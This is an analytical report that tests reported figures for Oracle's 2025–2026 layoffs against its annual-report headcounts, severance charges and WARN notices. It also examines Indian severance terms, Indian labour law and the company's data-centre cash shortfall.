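- gross layoffs on one day, meaning everyone Oracle dismissed on 31 March;
- gross layoffs over a year, meaning everyone it dismissed in fiscal 2026, in all rounds;
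- net headcount change, the difference between the number employed at two dates, after all dismissals, resignations and hires;
- jobs named in WARN notices, which US law requires only for some layoffs.

Suppose a company starts the year with 1,000 employees. It dismisses 100 of them on one day in March and another 50 in other months, 60 people resign, and it hires 120. It ends the year with 910 employees, a net fall of 90, which is smaller than the March layoffs alone. Suppose also that only 30 of the people it dismissed worked at US sites where the law required notice. Depending on what is counted, the correct figure is 100 for the March layoffs, 150 for all layoffs that year, 90 for the net fall in headcount, or 30 for the layoffs that required notice.

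When Oracle published its headcount in June 2026, many reports presented the net fall of 21,000 as a count of layoffs, including *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (Moon, 2026) and *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI* (Stan, 2026). The two figures would be equal only if Oracle hired as many people as resigned or retired. If it hired more, it laid off more than 21,000.

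### Where the 30,000 came from

The figure of 30,000 is the top of a range that the investment bank TD Cowen forecast about two months before the dismissals. In early February, Asianet Newsable reported that TD Cowen had written the previous week that Oracle could cut up to 30,000 jobs and sell Cerner, its health software business. India TV (2026), relying on the trade publication CIO, gave the full range as 20,000 to 30,000. It reported that TD Cowen believed US banks had become unwilling to finance Oracle's data centres and that Oracle was looking for other ways to meet its need for capital.

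The note therefore described options for a company under financial pressure. Oracle did not take all of them. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 still lists the health software among its products. BenefitsPRO (2026) reported on 12 March that Oracle was still evaluating the job cuts, and that executives had neither confirmed nor denied them on that month's earnings call.

The Next Web cited a TD Cowen estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 layoffs on 31 March, and described it as roughly 18% of the workforce. That percentage fits only the top of the range, since 20,000 would have been 12%. The range was the same as in February's forecast, and the article cited no new count. Other outlets then reported only the upper figure, some without calling it an estimate.

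The Indian news agency PTI also cited Oracle staff who put the total at about 30,000. These employees may have had inside information, but few people in a company of 162,000 would see a worldwide list of dismissals. Their accounts can't be treated as independent confirmation, because Indian media had been publishing the TD Cowen range since early February and the staff may have been repeating a number they had read.

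CNBC's report had the most direct sources but was less precise. It cited two people familiar with the matter for "thousands" of layoffs, as Singh and Dey noted. When Oracle dismissed more staff in September, news reports repeated the earlier range. Tech Times UK's *Oracle's Cold 6 AM Layoff Emails Hit Staff* (2026) explained that the range was an estimate for the whole restructuring, not a confirmed total for the new round.

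Some reports give a lower figure of 10,000, but it refers to different layoffs. India TV used it in February 2026, before the March dismissals, for jobs that Oracle had decided to cut in late 2025. Somatirtha's *Oracle Plans Up to 30,000 Layoffs to Fund Massive AI Push* also ties it to late 2025 and to the original $1.6 billion restructuring plan. Neither report names anyone who counted the 10,000.

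The figure of 10,000 may still be closer to the truth than the roughly 3,000 that other outlets reported for the same period. The $826 million in restructuring charges for June to November 2025 works out to about $83,000 per person if 10,000 people lost their jobs, and $275,000 if 3,000 did. The lower amount is far more plausible for severance.

### What the annual reports count

The most reliable numbers come from Oracle's annual reports, which give the number of full-time employees on 31 May each year. The table compares the reports for fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026.

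| Full-time employees | 31 May 2025 | 31 May 2026 | Change | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | **162,000** | **141,000** | **−21,000** | **−13%** |
| United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 | −16% |
| Other countries | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 | −12% |
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 | −14% |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 | −19% |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 | −8% |
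| Cloud and software operations | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 | −10% |
| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 | −8% |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | −33% |

The numbers in the reports appear to be rounded to the nearest thousand. The rounding makes little difference to the total, but the actual drop in hardware staff could be anywhere from a handful of people to almost 2,000.

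Research and sales account for 13,000 of the net fall of 21,000 jobs. The United States had 36% of the staff at the start of the year and accounted for 43% of the net fall. The remaining 12,000 is the net fall across all other countries combined, so it is not the same as the 12,000 dismissals the press reported for India alone.

The reports also show that average tenure stayed at about eight years, while the share of employees with at least ten years' service rose from 30% to 31%. The number of employees in that long-serving group fell by roughly 10%, compared with about 14% for everyone else. Some people passed the ten-year mark during the year, which makes the comparison less exact, but these figures give no sign that the company lost mainly its longest-serving staff.

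### Can 30,000 layoffs fit a net fall of 21,000?

They can, if Oracle hired enough people or if enough of those it dismissed were still on the payroll on 31 May. The relationship is simple arithmetic:

hires + dismissed staff still employed on 31 May = dismissals + resignations and retirements − 21,000

Oracle's annual report does not give the number of hires, resignations or retirements, so the next table shows two cases, one in which 8,000 people (about 5% of the workforce) left by choice and one in which 15,000 (about 10%) did. Both cases include an assumed 3,000 dismissals earlier in the year.

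| Dismissed around 31 March | Dismissed in the year | Hires and staff on notice needed if 8,000 left by choice | Needed if 15,000 left by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| 20,000 | 23,000 | 10,000 | 17,000 |
| 30,000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 27,000 |

If the earlier rounds cost 10,000 jobs instead of 3,000, every number in the last three columns rises by 7,000.

Staff serving notice can explain only a small part of the 20,000 in the United States, at least going by public notices. Oracle's notices for California, Washington and New York cover 1,239 people whose jobs were to end on or after 1 June, the day after the headcount date. In a letter to Missouri's workforce office, Oracle (2026) gave notice of another 539 layoffs in Kansas City, with jobs ending between 26 May and 1 June. The headcount therefore included at most 1,778 of these people, assuming that Oracle counts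 staff on notice as employees.

According to the Kansas City letter, Oracle was notifying staff there individually between 27 and 31 March, so some of them probably knew before the worldwide emails went out.

The number of people on notice in other countries is unknown. Long notice periods and consultation rules in parts of Europe could have kept many dismissed employees on the payroll until the summer. Romania's June 2026 cuts don't help explain the gap. Eurofound dates the announcement of roughly 526 dismissals there to 25 June, so when the financial year ended on 31 May, those employees were in the headcount because Oracle had not yet dismissed them.

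Most of the difference would therefore have to come from hiring, and Oracle certainly hired during the year. It filled 20% of its open positions above entry level with its own staff, down from 29% the year before, so roughly four in five presumably went to outsiders. The number of hires can't be calculated without knowing how many positions there were. In August 2025 Oracle was still recruiting for its cloud business while dismissing cloud staff, according to CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Employees With OCI, Media Services, Sovereign Cloud*.

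Even so, 20,000 jobs is a lot, equal to 12% of the workforce at the start of the year, in a period when Oracle was shrinking. A March total of 30,000 is possible, but only if Oracle was also hiring heavily, many people abroad were on notice, or both. A total of 20,000 would require much less of either.

The table also casts some doubt on totals as low as 10,000. If Oracle cut 10,000 jobs on top of 3,000 earlier layoffs and 8,000 voluntary departures, it could not have hired anyone all year. It did hire, so at least one of those three numbers would have to be higher.

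### What the severance charge implies

The cost of the layoffs is another check on the total. Oracle booked $822 million in restructuring charges between March and May 2026. That is about $27,000 per person if 30,000 people lost their jobs, $41,000 if 20,000 did and $82,000 if 10,000 did.

Whether $27,000 is too low depends on who lost their jobs. Under the US formula, someone with eight years' service would receive 11 weeks' base pay, or about $32,000 on a salary of $150,000. But the median Oracle employee worldwide receives $94,740 in total compensation, according to SmarterArticles, which cites the company's 2026 proxy statement. Eleven weeks of that would be about $20,000, and at that average $822 million would cover some 41,000 people.

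But Oracle does not apply the US formula everywhere, and the cost of dismissing someone varies widely between countries. The next table uses two invented mixes of staff. In both, dismissing someone costs $10,000 in lower-wage countries (four months' pay at $30,000 a year) and $80,000 in high-wage countries outside the United States (ten months' pay at $96,000 a year).

| Assumption | Cheaper mix | Costlier mix |
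|---|---|---|
| US staff | 40% of the total; 8 years' service, $150,000 salary; $32,000 each | 50% of the total; 15 years' service, $180,000 salary; $62,000 each |
| Lower-wage countries | 50% of the total | 20% of the total |
| Other high-wage countries | 10% of the total | 30% of the total |
| Average cost per person | $25,800 | $57,000 |
| People covered by $822 million | about 32,000 | about 14,000 |

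Both mixes are plausible, and one gives more than twice as many people as the other, so the charge doesn't show whether Oracle dismissed 15,000 people or 30,000. It fits less easily with 10,000, which would mean an average of $82,000 per person. If all 10,000 had been in the United States, the typical person would have received the maximum of 26 weeks' pay on a salary of about $164,000, and only people with at least 23 years' service qualify for the maximum. A larger share of staff in countries where dismissal is expensive could produce the same average, as could large costs other than severance.

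The two press figures are also hard to reconcile. Oracle booked almost the same amount in the six months to November 2025 ($826 million) as in the three months to May 2026 ($822 million). If the first period covered 10,000 people and the second 30,000, the average cost per person must have fallen by two thirds. A shift towards recent hires or lower-wage countries could explain part of such a fall. Otherwise, the late 2025 figure is too low, the March figure is too high, or both.

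### Why the WARN notices name so few jobs

According to SmarterArticles, the financial news site TheStreet had counted at least 2,578 Oracle job cuts by September 2026 in WARN notices filed that year. These notices are public records of some US layoffs. The count is far below the net fall of 9,000 in Oracle's US workforce, but the two numbers cover different periods. TheStreet counted by calendar year and included 800 jobs from September, which belong to fiscal 2027.

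The next table combines the filings in the US WARN layoff notices database with the Missouri letter, which is missing from it, and the September figures that SmarterArticles reports.

| Jobs named in notices | August–October 2025 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 548 | 702 | 441 |
| Washington | 266 | 475 | 359 |
| Missouri | 0 | 539 | 0 |
| New York | 0 | 62 | 0 |
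| Total | 814 | 1,778 | 800 |

The last two columns add up to 2,578, the same as TheStreet's figure. The first two columns cover the notices for fiscal 2026 and add up to 2,592, which is close to that figure only by coincidence. Washington accounts for 741 of the 2,592, matching the headline of Bramwell (2026), *Oracle Laid Off 741 Seattle Employees in One Year. It’s Blaming AI*, although the March notice also covered remote workers elsewhere in the state.

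The sources differ slightly because figures changed after filing. Oracle's first notice for Washington, in March, listed 491 jobs, not 475. In *Oracle cuts over 600 Bay Area jobs in new waves of layoffs*, Avalos found 654 jobs in the letters for Redwood City, Santa Clara and Pleasanton, two more than the database lists for the same area.

The gap is wider than the difference between 2,592 and 9,000, because many of the people named had not yet left when Oracle counted its staff on 31 May. Subtracting the 1,239 whose jobs were to end in June or July, and adding 65 from an earlier Alabama notice that took effect in June 2025, leaves at most about 1,400 who had gone by then. Roughly 7,600 of the net fall must have another explanation.

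Part of the gap comes from people who resigned or retired and whom Oracle did not replace, since WARN notices never include such departures. If between 5% and 10% of US staff left by choice during the year, that would account for about 2,700 to 5,400 people. Even if Oracle hired nobody in the United States, this leaves some 2,000 to 5,000 dismissals that do not appear in the known notices, and each US hire would raise that number by one.

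So many layoffs could go unrecorded because the federal Act sets its thresholds for a single site. Some states go further. Washington's law, which took effect in July 2025, has no one-third test and may count layoffs at several sites together, according to Seyfarth's *Workforce Reductions in Washington* (2026). California and New York have their own laws.

Oracle's filings follow this pattern closely. Of the 2,592 jobs, 2,053 were in those three states. The other 539 were in Kansas City, where the layoff exceeded the federal threshold of 500, which applies whatever the size of the site. Texas, where Oracle has its headquarters, has no comparable state law, and the database contains no Oracle notice from there for this period. The database may have missed one, as it missed Missouri's, but Oracle could also have dismissed several hundred people in Austin without having to file anything.

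The number of jobs in the notices is therefore a minimum for US layoffs. It is also a poor guide to how the cuts fell across the country, since a state with a strict notice law will appear to have lost more jobs than a state without one.

### Which parts of the company lost staff

Oracle's annual reports divide its staff by function, not by product. An engineer who works on hospital records and one who works on databases are both counted under research and development, so there is no official headcount for Oracle Health, NetSuite or Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. Most of the information about these units comes from employees. The next table separates the filings from weaker evidence.

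| Unit or function | What is known | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | Net fall of 6,000 (19%) in fiscal 2026 | Filing |
| Research and development | Net fall of 7,000 (14%) in fiscal 2026 | Filing |
| Kansas City campus | 539 layoffs in March 2026 | Filing |
| Revenue and Health Sciences | Cuts of at least 30% in March 2026 | Staff account |
| SaaS and Virtual Operations Services | Cuts of at least 30% in March 2026 | Staff account |
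| Oracle Health and NetSuite | Layoffs in March and September 2026; size unknown | Staff accounts |
| Security | Layoffs in March 2026; size unknown | Staff accounts |
| Cloud infrastructure | Layoffs in August 2025 and in March and September 2026; size unknown | Staff accounts |
| Whole company | 20,000 to 30,000 layoffs | Estimate, made before the event |

CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Sales, Engineering, Security*, the best overview of the March round, describes about 40 people who said on LinkedIn that they had lost their jobs. About half worked in sales, marketing, partnerships, consulting or customer success, many of them at NetSuite. The engineers included an architect for the Java platform with 13 years at Oracle and a director who had led more than 120 engineers at Oracle Health in the United States, India and Romania. The security staff included the senior director of a programme that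 tested Oracle's cloud by attacking it.

CRN chose these posts to look for patterns, and salespeople may be more active on LinkedIn than engineers. But the annual report also points to heavy cuts in sales. Sales and marketing lost a larger share of its staff than any other function except the tiny hardware group.

The Kansas City letter is more reliable than the posts because it lists every job title at one site. Half of the 539 jobs fall into five groups:

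- 85 software developers;
- 67 people in sales and business development;
- 42 product managers;
- 39 program managers;
- 37 systems analysts.

Cerner had its headquarters in the Kansas City area before Oracle bought it in 2022, so many of these people probably worked on health software. Their job titles can't confirm this, because only about seven are plainly medical, such as "clinical terminologist", and a software developer's title doesn't show which product they worked on.

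Oracle laid off staff in cloud infrastructure, the fastest-growing of its main businesses and the reason for its data centres. According to CRN, those who lost their jobs in March included an engineer responsible for the cloud's email delivery service and another who had spent more than 21 years at Oracle and worked on the system that directs traffic to its cloud services. A third had helped to set up new cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which Oracle serves each part of the world. Oracle also cut cloud infrastructure jobs in the rounds of August 2025 and September 2026.

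The cloud infrastructure business could have gained staff overall while dismissing some of its engineers, since Hale reported that hiring continued for AI and data centre roles. The annual report doesn't show whether it did. Its "cloud and software" line, which fell by 3,000, combines the people who run Oracle's cloud with those who support its older software, and the engineers who develop the cloud are probably counted under research and development.

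The evidence for the September round is even thinner. *Oracle cuts 359 Washington jobs in latest AI-driven layoffs* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the 359 cuts in Washington fell heavily on technical engineering and management roles. Tech Times UK quotes a Reddit user who said that half of their team in a customer support organisation had gone, including managers and directors, but the site had not verified the claim.

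## India: the figure of 12,000 and the terms of leaving

Oracle has never said how many people it dismissed in India. The widely repeated figure of 12,000 comes from two dismissed employees whom the news agency PTI quoted on 31 March 2026. Other company sources put the number at 2,500 to 3,000. Either figure is possible given Oracle's annual reports, but the lower one fits them better.

### Where the 12,000 comes from

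*Oracle lays off 12,000 staff in India; another round likely* (Malik, 2026) carried PTI's report late that evening. The two employees, one of whom worked in human resources, said Oracle had laid off around 12,000 people in India and was planning another mass layoff within a month. PTI put the Indian workforce at about 30,000, including those dismissed, so by the employees' count about two in five had lost their jobs. Oracle declined to comment.

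PTI did not report how either employee knew the total, though someone in human resources could have seen a list of dismissals. It's also unclear whether Oracle had finished sending the emails. ThePrint's *Fear & despair outside Oracle office. 'It was ruthless, we're all replaceable'* (2026) describes one that arrived at 6 a.m. on Tuesday 31 March, while Rediff's *What Oracle Layoffs Signal For Techies* (2026) dates the news in India to early Wednesday. If some emails went out on Wednesday, the figure of 12,000 was partly a forecast of dismissals still to come.

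The lower figure also appears in the Rediff article, which cites company sources and gives an Indian workforce of 50,000. On those numbers, Oracle dismissed 5% or 6% of its Indian staff. StartupTalky's *Oracle Cuts Thousands of Jobs in 6 AM Email Shock* (2026) gives "more than 2,500" out of 50,000 and quotes a source who put the Indian cuts "in the low thousands". The two articles may rely on the same people, so they don't count as independent confirmation. Company sources may also want to play down a layoff, and dismissed employees may overestimate one.

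StartupTalky also mentions a screenshot that supposedly showed Oracle's Slack user count falling by 10,000 overnight. If that drop was the worldwide total, 12,000 people in India can't have lost access by then. But the employee in ThePrint's account didn't lose access to Slack until the afternoon, so an early count could have missed many people.

Later coverage changed what the 12,000 referred to. By September, The New Indian Express' *Oracle India layoffs may affect up to 2,500 employees* (2026) gave 10,000 to 12,000 as India's share of the 21,000 jobs Oracle had cut over a whole year. People Matters' *India may have absorbed over half of Oracle's 21,000 job cuts* (2026) based its headline on the same comparison but noted that Oracle had not confirmed the Indian figure. The comparison doesn't work because the Indian figure counts dismissals, while the 21,000 is a net fall in headcount.

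### Testing the figure against Oracle's headcount

Oracle's annual reports give no headcount for India, but they show a net fall of 12,000 employees outside the United States in fiscal 2026, the same as the reported number of layoffs in India. If Oracle dismissed 12,000 people in India, it must have offset every other departure outside the United States, mostly by hiring. Dismissed staff who were still on the payroll on 31 May could also have made the recorded fall smaller, but probably few of them were in India, where employees reported only one month's notice.

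Oracle had already cut about a tenth of its Indian workforce in August 2025, in the same financial year, according to People Matters' *Oracle lays off 10% of India staff in cloud and AI restructuring* (2025). That would be about 2,900 people if Oracle employed 28,824 in India, the number in Storyboard18's *Oracle lays off nearly 10% of workforce in India amid global restructuring*. Oracle also cut jobs in Romania, Canada, Mexico and other countries.

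The next table shows how many people Oracle would have needed to hire if 5% or 10% of its 104,000 staff outside the United States had left by choice. It assumes that Oracle dismissed 4,000 staff abroad in addition to those it dismissed in India around 31 March.

| Dismissed in India around 31 March | Hires needed if 5% left by choice | Hires needed if 10% left by choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 200 | 5,400 |
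| 12,000 | 9,200 | 14,400 |

A total of 12,000 is therefore possible only if Oracle hired thousands of people abroad in a year when it was shrinking. Former employees told The New Indian Express that many workers were resigning because they feared layoffs, which would mean Oracle had to hire even more. One of them claimed that Oracle wanted more contract staff, but a count of full-time employees would not normally include contractors.

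Estimates of Oracle's Indian workforce provide a second check. In September 2025, Outlook Business' *Oracle Lays Off 100 Staff in India amid AI-led Global Job Cuts* put it at about 30,000. A year later, The New Indian Express' *Oracle layoffs, Microsoft PIPs* (2026) still put it at roughly 30,000, and Free Press Journal's *Oracle India Cuts Jobs Again* put it at 27,000.

| Date of estimate | Employees in India | Source |
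|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 28,824 | Storyboard18 |
| September 2025 | about 30,000 | Outlook Business |
| 31 March 2026 | about 30,000, before the cuts | PTI, in Malik |
| 2 April 2026 | 50,000 | Rediff |
| 1 September 2026 | roughly 30,000 | The New Indian Express |
| 16 September 2026 | 27,000 | Free Press Journal |

Cutting 12,000 jobs from 30,000 would leave 18,000, far below both estimates for September 2026. Cutting 3,000 would leave 27,000, which fits them better. This is only weak evidence for the lower count, because none of the estimates comes from Oracle and the later figure of 30,000 may be an old one that nobody updated.

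Free Press Journal instead describes the 27,000 as a fall from nearly 50,000. That would be a loss of 23,000 people, almost twice the net fall in all countries outside the United States up to May. The September layoffs could explain a few thousand of the difference. To explain the rest, Oracle would have had to add several thousand people outside India and the United States, or lose many more in India over the summer. The two estimates probably cover different groups. The higher one might, for example, include subsidiaries or contractors.

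### The second round

It is unclear whether the further mass layoff that PTI's sources expected within a month took place. A former employee told The New Indian Express about resigning "days before the layoffs in April-May". This might refer to a separate round or to the March dismissals, since people with a month's notice would have left around the end of April. Free Press Journal's *AI Reshuffle* (2026) counts the September layoffs as Oracle's second round of the year, so by its count there was no separate round in the spring. Smaller cuts may have continued without being counted as a round.

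The September layoffs reached India, but estimates of their size vary. Current and former employees told The New Indian Express that 2,000 to 2,500 people had lost their jobs, while some claimed 3,000 to 4,000. The Pioneer's *Oracle begins a fresh round of layoffs in India* (2026) cites internal estimates, reported by the news site Moneycontrol, of 7,000 to 10,000 layoffs worldwide. It also cites a report that Oracle had withdrawn job offers to students in India, who would not be counted in the layoffs because they had not started work.

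### The severance package

Oracle has not published its Indian severance terms. The version in Free Press Journal's *Oracle Corporation Fires Up To 30,000 Employees; India Layoffs Estimated At 12,000* (2026), which reprints PTI's report, contains:

- 15 days' pay for each completed year of service;
- one month's pay for the notice period;
- a top-up of two months' pay;
- unpaid wages up to the termination date;
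- payment for unused leave, known in India as leave encashment;
- gratuity, a lump sum that Indian law generally gives employees who leave after at least five years.

Posts on Reddit add 20,000 rupees for health insurance and a second 15 days' pay for each year of service. Free Press Journal later reported that labour law requires the first 15 days and that Oracle was offering the second as a goodwill payment. Someone with two and a half years' service would count as having three and would receive six months' pay: three for service, one for notice and two as the top-up.

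If 15 days is half a month and *n* is the number of counted years, the main payments in months are:

PTI's version: 0.5*n* + 1 + 2

version with the second 15 days: *n* + 1 + 2

Someone with eight years' service would receive 7 months' pay under PTI's version and 11 months' under the other. Gratuity would add about 4.6 months of basic wages, because the law requires 15 days' wages per year of service and treats a month as 26 working days. The employee would also receive payment for unused leave and the Rs 20,000.

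Both versions may be accurate. Most outlets repeated a formula from a Reddit post. Open Magazine's *12,000 Jobs Gone* quotes the post, which limits the formula to the database organisation at Oracle's development centre in Bengaluru. Other units may have had different terms.

Some press reports, however, misread that post. Open Magazine and Business Today both give a total of about three months and 15 days, plus benefits linked to length of service. They add 15 days only once to the notice pay and the top-up, although the post gives 15 days *per year*. NDTV's *Inside Oracle's India Layoffs* gives the same total and also lists notice pay and a month of "gardening leave" as separate items. Gardening leave is a notice period during which the employee is paid but does not work, but the Reddit user described it as an alternative to notice pay.

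The outlets also disagree about whether the formula uses base salary (NDTV) or gross salary (Free Press Journal). The difference could change the payout considerably, because Indian employers often pay a large part of salary as allowances on top of basic pay.

Even the lower version of the Indian formula gives far more months of pay than the US formula, which gives 11 weeks for eight years' service. The Indian formula also has no reported maximum. The cash amount may still be smaller, since Indian salaries are generally lower.

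### Retrenchment and resignation in Indian law

Under Indian law, *retrenchment* means an employer ending a worker's job for almost any reason other than misconduct. It excludes voluntary retirement, reaching retirement age and the end of a fixed-term contract. The rules on retrenchment do not apply to an employee who resigns, because the employer has not ended the job.

The Industrial Disputes Act of 1947 governed retrenchment until 21 November 2025, when the Industrial Relations Code, one of four new labour codes, replaced it. The Code therefore applied to the March dismissals.

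The rules protect people whom the old Act called "workmen" and the Code calls "workers". These include people in manual, skilled, technical, operational and clerical jobs, but not those who mainly manage or administer. Supervisors count only if they earn no more than a fixed monthly amount. Technical staff have no such limit, so even a highly paid software engineer can be a worker. Courts look at a person's actual duties, not the job title. Many of Oracle's engineers could therefore qualify, but a director who runs a large team probably would not.

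An employer that retrenches a worker with at least a year's service must:

- give one month's written notice with reasons, or a month's pay instead;
- pay 15 days' average wages for each completed year, counting a final part of more than six months as a year;
- notify the government.

It should also normally choose the most recently hired people in each category first, unless it records a reason for doing otherwise.

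Employers also need the government's permission to dismiss workers in some factories, mines and plantations. Madhyamam reports a labour minister telling parliament that the 1947 Act required establishments with at least 100 employees to ask first, but this summary omits that the rule covered only those three kinds of workplace. The Code keeps this restriction. An ordinary software office is none of these, so Oracle probably needed no permission to dismiss its office staff, whether 3,000 or 12,000.

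| Rule | Industrial Disputes Act | Industrial Relations Code |
|---|---|---|
| Pay above which supervisors lose protection | Rs 10,000 a month | Rs 18,000 a month |
| Notice for ordinary retrenchment | One month, or pay instead | The same |
| Compensation | 15 days' pay per year | The same, unless the government sets another rate |
| Workers at a factory, mine or plantation before permission is needed | 100 | 300 |
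| Priority for retrenched workers when the employer hires again | No time limit | One year |
| Payment into a reskilling fund | None | 15 days' wages per retrenched worker |

The fund passes the reskilling payment on to the worker as a single sum. It is not among the items that Oracle employees reported.

### Why a "voluntary" resignation matters

According to PTI, the severance package was only for people who "voluntarily and amicably resign". NDTV listed a condition only for the two-month top-up, which required a signed separation agreement. Free Press Journal warned that people who refused to sign might lose their severance.

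It matters which of these is correct, because the notice pay and the first 15 days per year match the legal minimum for a retrenched worker. Oracle may offer extra money in return for a resignation. But if it ended a worker's job and paid nothing unless the worker agreed to call it a resignation, it would be withholding money the law requires it to pay.

The next table shows what is at stake for someone with eight years' service. It assumes a manager's contract provides one month's notice and excludes gratuity, leave pay and the reskilling payment.

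| Months of pay | Worker | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Due without signing | 5 | 1 |
| After signing, PTI's version | 7 | 7 |
| After signing, with the second 15 days per year | 11 | 11 |
| Gain from signing | 2 or 6 | 6 or 10 |

A manager stands to gain much more money by signing than a worker does, because the law guarantees managers less. Signing also makes it harder for a worker to challenge the dismissal. A labour court can treat a resignation as a dismissal if the employer forced it, but a worker who signed has to overcome a written statement that the resignation was voluntary.

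Oracle's own email would help with that argument because it shows that the employee did not choose to leave. In the Indian version, Oracle wrote that it had decided to streamline operations and that "the position you currently hold will become redundant". The employee in ThePrint's account also had to sign a termination letter, rather than a resignation letter, to get severance. The accounts don't reproduce the full separation agreement, so it's unclear how Oracle reconciled the two.

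Resignations also leave less of a public record. Oracle would have to notify the government if it retrenched workers, but not if they resigned. This may be one reason India has no official count comparable to the one US WARN notices provide.

### Complaints and official responses

On 2 April, the All India IT and ITES Employees' Union accused Oracle of "forceful and illegal retrenchment" and of pressuring staff to resign without adequate notice. Gupta (2026), in *AIITEU slams Oracle layoffs, alleges illegal retrenchment as 30,000 laid off globally*, reports that the union called for regular labour inspections and penalties for companies that break the law. The union cited the Industrial Disputes Act, which the new Code had replaced more than four months earlier. The Code keeps the main duties on notice and compensation, so this mistake does not invalidate the complaint. But the union's statement,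 as reported, includes no individual cases or documents to show whether Oracle broke those rules.

Raja Ram Singh, a member of parliament, wrote to the national labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, on the same day. According to Singh's party, CPI(ML) (2026), the letter asked the ministry to demand an explanation from Oracle, prevent arbitrary mass layoffs and strengthen protection against sudden dismissal. The ministry is not publicly known to have replied, and no labour department is known to have ruled on the dismissals.

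The national ministry may also regard this as a matter for the states. When Infosys, an Indian IT company, dismissed nearly 700 trainees, the ministry passed the complaint to Karnataka's government, which it called the appropriate authority, according to Outlook Business' *Infosys 'Laid-Off' Employees Seek PMO's Intervention Over Unfair Termination*. Oracle's Bengaluru offices are also in Karnataka.

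Karnataka has questioned an employer about layoffs before. In July 2025 its labour minister, Santosh Lad, asked Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) to explain reported mass layoffs. The Week's *Summoned TCS for consultation on layoffs Karnataka Labour Minister Santosh Lad* (2025) also quotes Lad as saying the state had exempted "sunrise" industries from labour laws for years, subject to conditions. The exemption for IT companies mainly concerns standing orders, the written rules on working conditions and discipline, so it would not by itself remove a worker's right to retrenchment pay.

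People Matters reports that NITES, another IT workers' group, made a similar complaint about resignations at TCS. The group called forced resignations unlawful and asked Maharashtra's government to halt terminations until TCS had followed the legal procedure.

### Why India?

India may not have lost a disproportionate share of jobs. It had between 19% and 31% of Oracle's 162,000 employees, depending on whether the Indian workforce was 30,000 or 50,000. If Oracle laid off 30,000 people worldwide, 12,000 layoffs in India would be 40% of the total, well above India's share of employees, while 3,000 would be 10%, well below it. Most explanations for why India was hit so hard assume that the figure of 12,000 is correct.

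One explanation is that Oracle employs many software engineers in India and that AI now helps smaller teams write the same software. People Matters' *Oracle layoffs may touch 30,000 globally* quotes Mike Sicilia, one of Oracle's two chief executives, making the claim about AI, but for Oracle's engineering teams in general. The evidence from India is mixed. In September, Moneycontrol's sources said that product engineering had lost the most jobs, with fewer cuts in support and consulting. According to Free Press Journal, The Economic Times found that routine support, older database administration and back-office cloud work were more exposed than product development.

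Others point to ageing products. An Oracle employee told Business Standard, in the article Rediff carries, that an internal circular described certain "legacy roles" as redundant. The former employee who spoke to The New Indian Express also called some of Oracle's software outdated. But most of the Indian jobs Oracle cut in August 2025 were in its fast-growing cloud infrastructure business, so old products can't be the whole reason.

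Pareekh Jain, an analyst who runs a consultancy, attributed most such layoffs to both AI-driven efficiency and the need to pay for AI hardware. Jain told Business Standard that about 10,000 people had lost their jobs the previous year across all of India's global capability centres, the in-house offices that foreign companies run there. If the figure of 12,000 is right, Oracle alone cut more jobs than that. The need for money does not explain a focus on India, because cutting a job there saves less than cutting a similar, higher-paid job in the United States. Before the September round, Outlook Business reported that Oracle had set budget targets across the company and that senior and higher-paid staff were thought to be among the most vulnerable.

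US labour law is the weakest explanation. Merugu Sridhar, a former employee who claimed to have lost a job at Oracle for protesting against 16-hour shifts, told PTI that most of Oracle's Indian staff in the United States had been affected because US law strictly protects American citizens from retrenchment, citing friends and contacts in human resources. But the WARN Act, which covers mass layoffs, requires only notice and applies regardless of nationality. Oracle's US workforce also shrank by a larger percentage in fiscal 2026 than its workforce abroad.

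## Whether the cuts paid for data centres

The job cuts probably save Oracle $2 billion to $3 billion a year. Its capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 was $55.7 billion, so the savings could not have paid for the data centres, although they could noticeably increase its profits. Much of the coverage still gave financing as the reason for the layoffs. For example, The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026) described a company "eliminating tens of thousands of employees to close the gap" between its AI plans and what it could afford.

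This financing explanation combines four claims:

1. Oracle was spending more cash than it earned.
2. Investors and lenders were putting pressure on it.
3. The cuts saved enough money to matter.
4. Oracle made the cuts for that reason.

The first two are well supported, but both would be true even if Oracle had cut the jobs for some other reason.

### Oracle's shortage of cash

In fiscal 2024 Oracle's operations brought in far more cash than the company spent on data centres and equipment. By fiscal 2026 it was spending more on them than its operations brought in.

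| $ billion | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 18.7 | 20.8 | 32.0 | 23.1 |
| Capital expenditure | 6.9 | 21.2 | 55.7 | 28.5 |
| Free cash flow | 11.8 | −0.4 | −23.7 | −5.4 |
| Dividends paid | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 1.6 |

The last column comes from Oracle's quarterly report, as cited by SmarterArticles. Oracle's capital spending in those three months was more than half its total for fiscal 2026. Cash from operations nearly tripled from a year earlier, with much of it coming from customers. Without that increase, free cash flow would have been far lower. Over the twelve months to August 2026, free cash flow was about minus $29 billion.

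Oracle's annual report shows how it covered the gap in fiscal 2026:

| Cash in | $ billion | Cash out | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior notes (bonds) | 42.7 | Capital expenditure | 55.7 |
| Operations | 32.0 | Dividends | 5.8 |
| Preferred stock | 5.0 | Scheduled debt repayments | 5.0 |
| Sale of investments, mainly Ampere | 4.9 | Other | 2.1 |
| Short-term financing of capital expenditure | 3.3 | Added to cash and securities | 20.7 |
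| Employee stock programmes | 1.3 | | |

*The two sides differ slightly because of rounding and exchange rates.*

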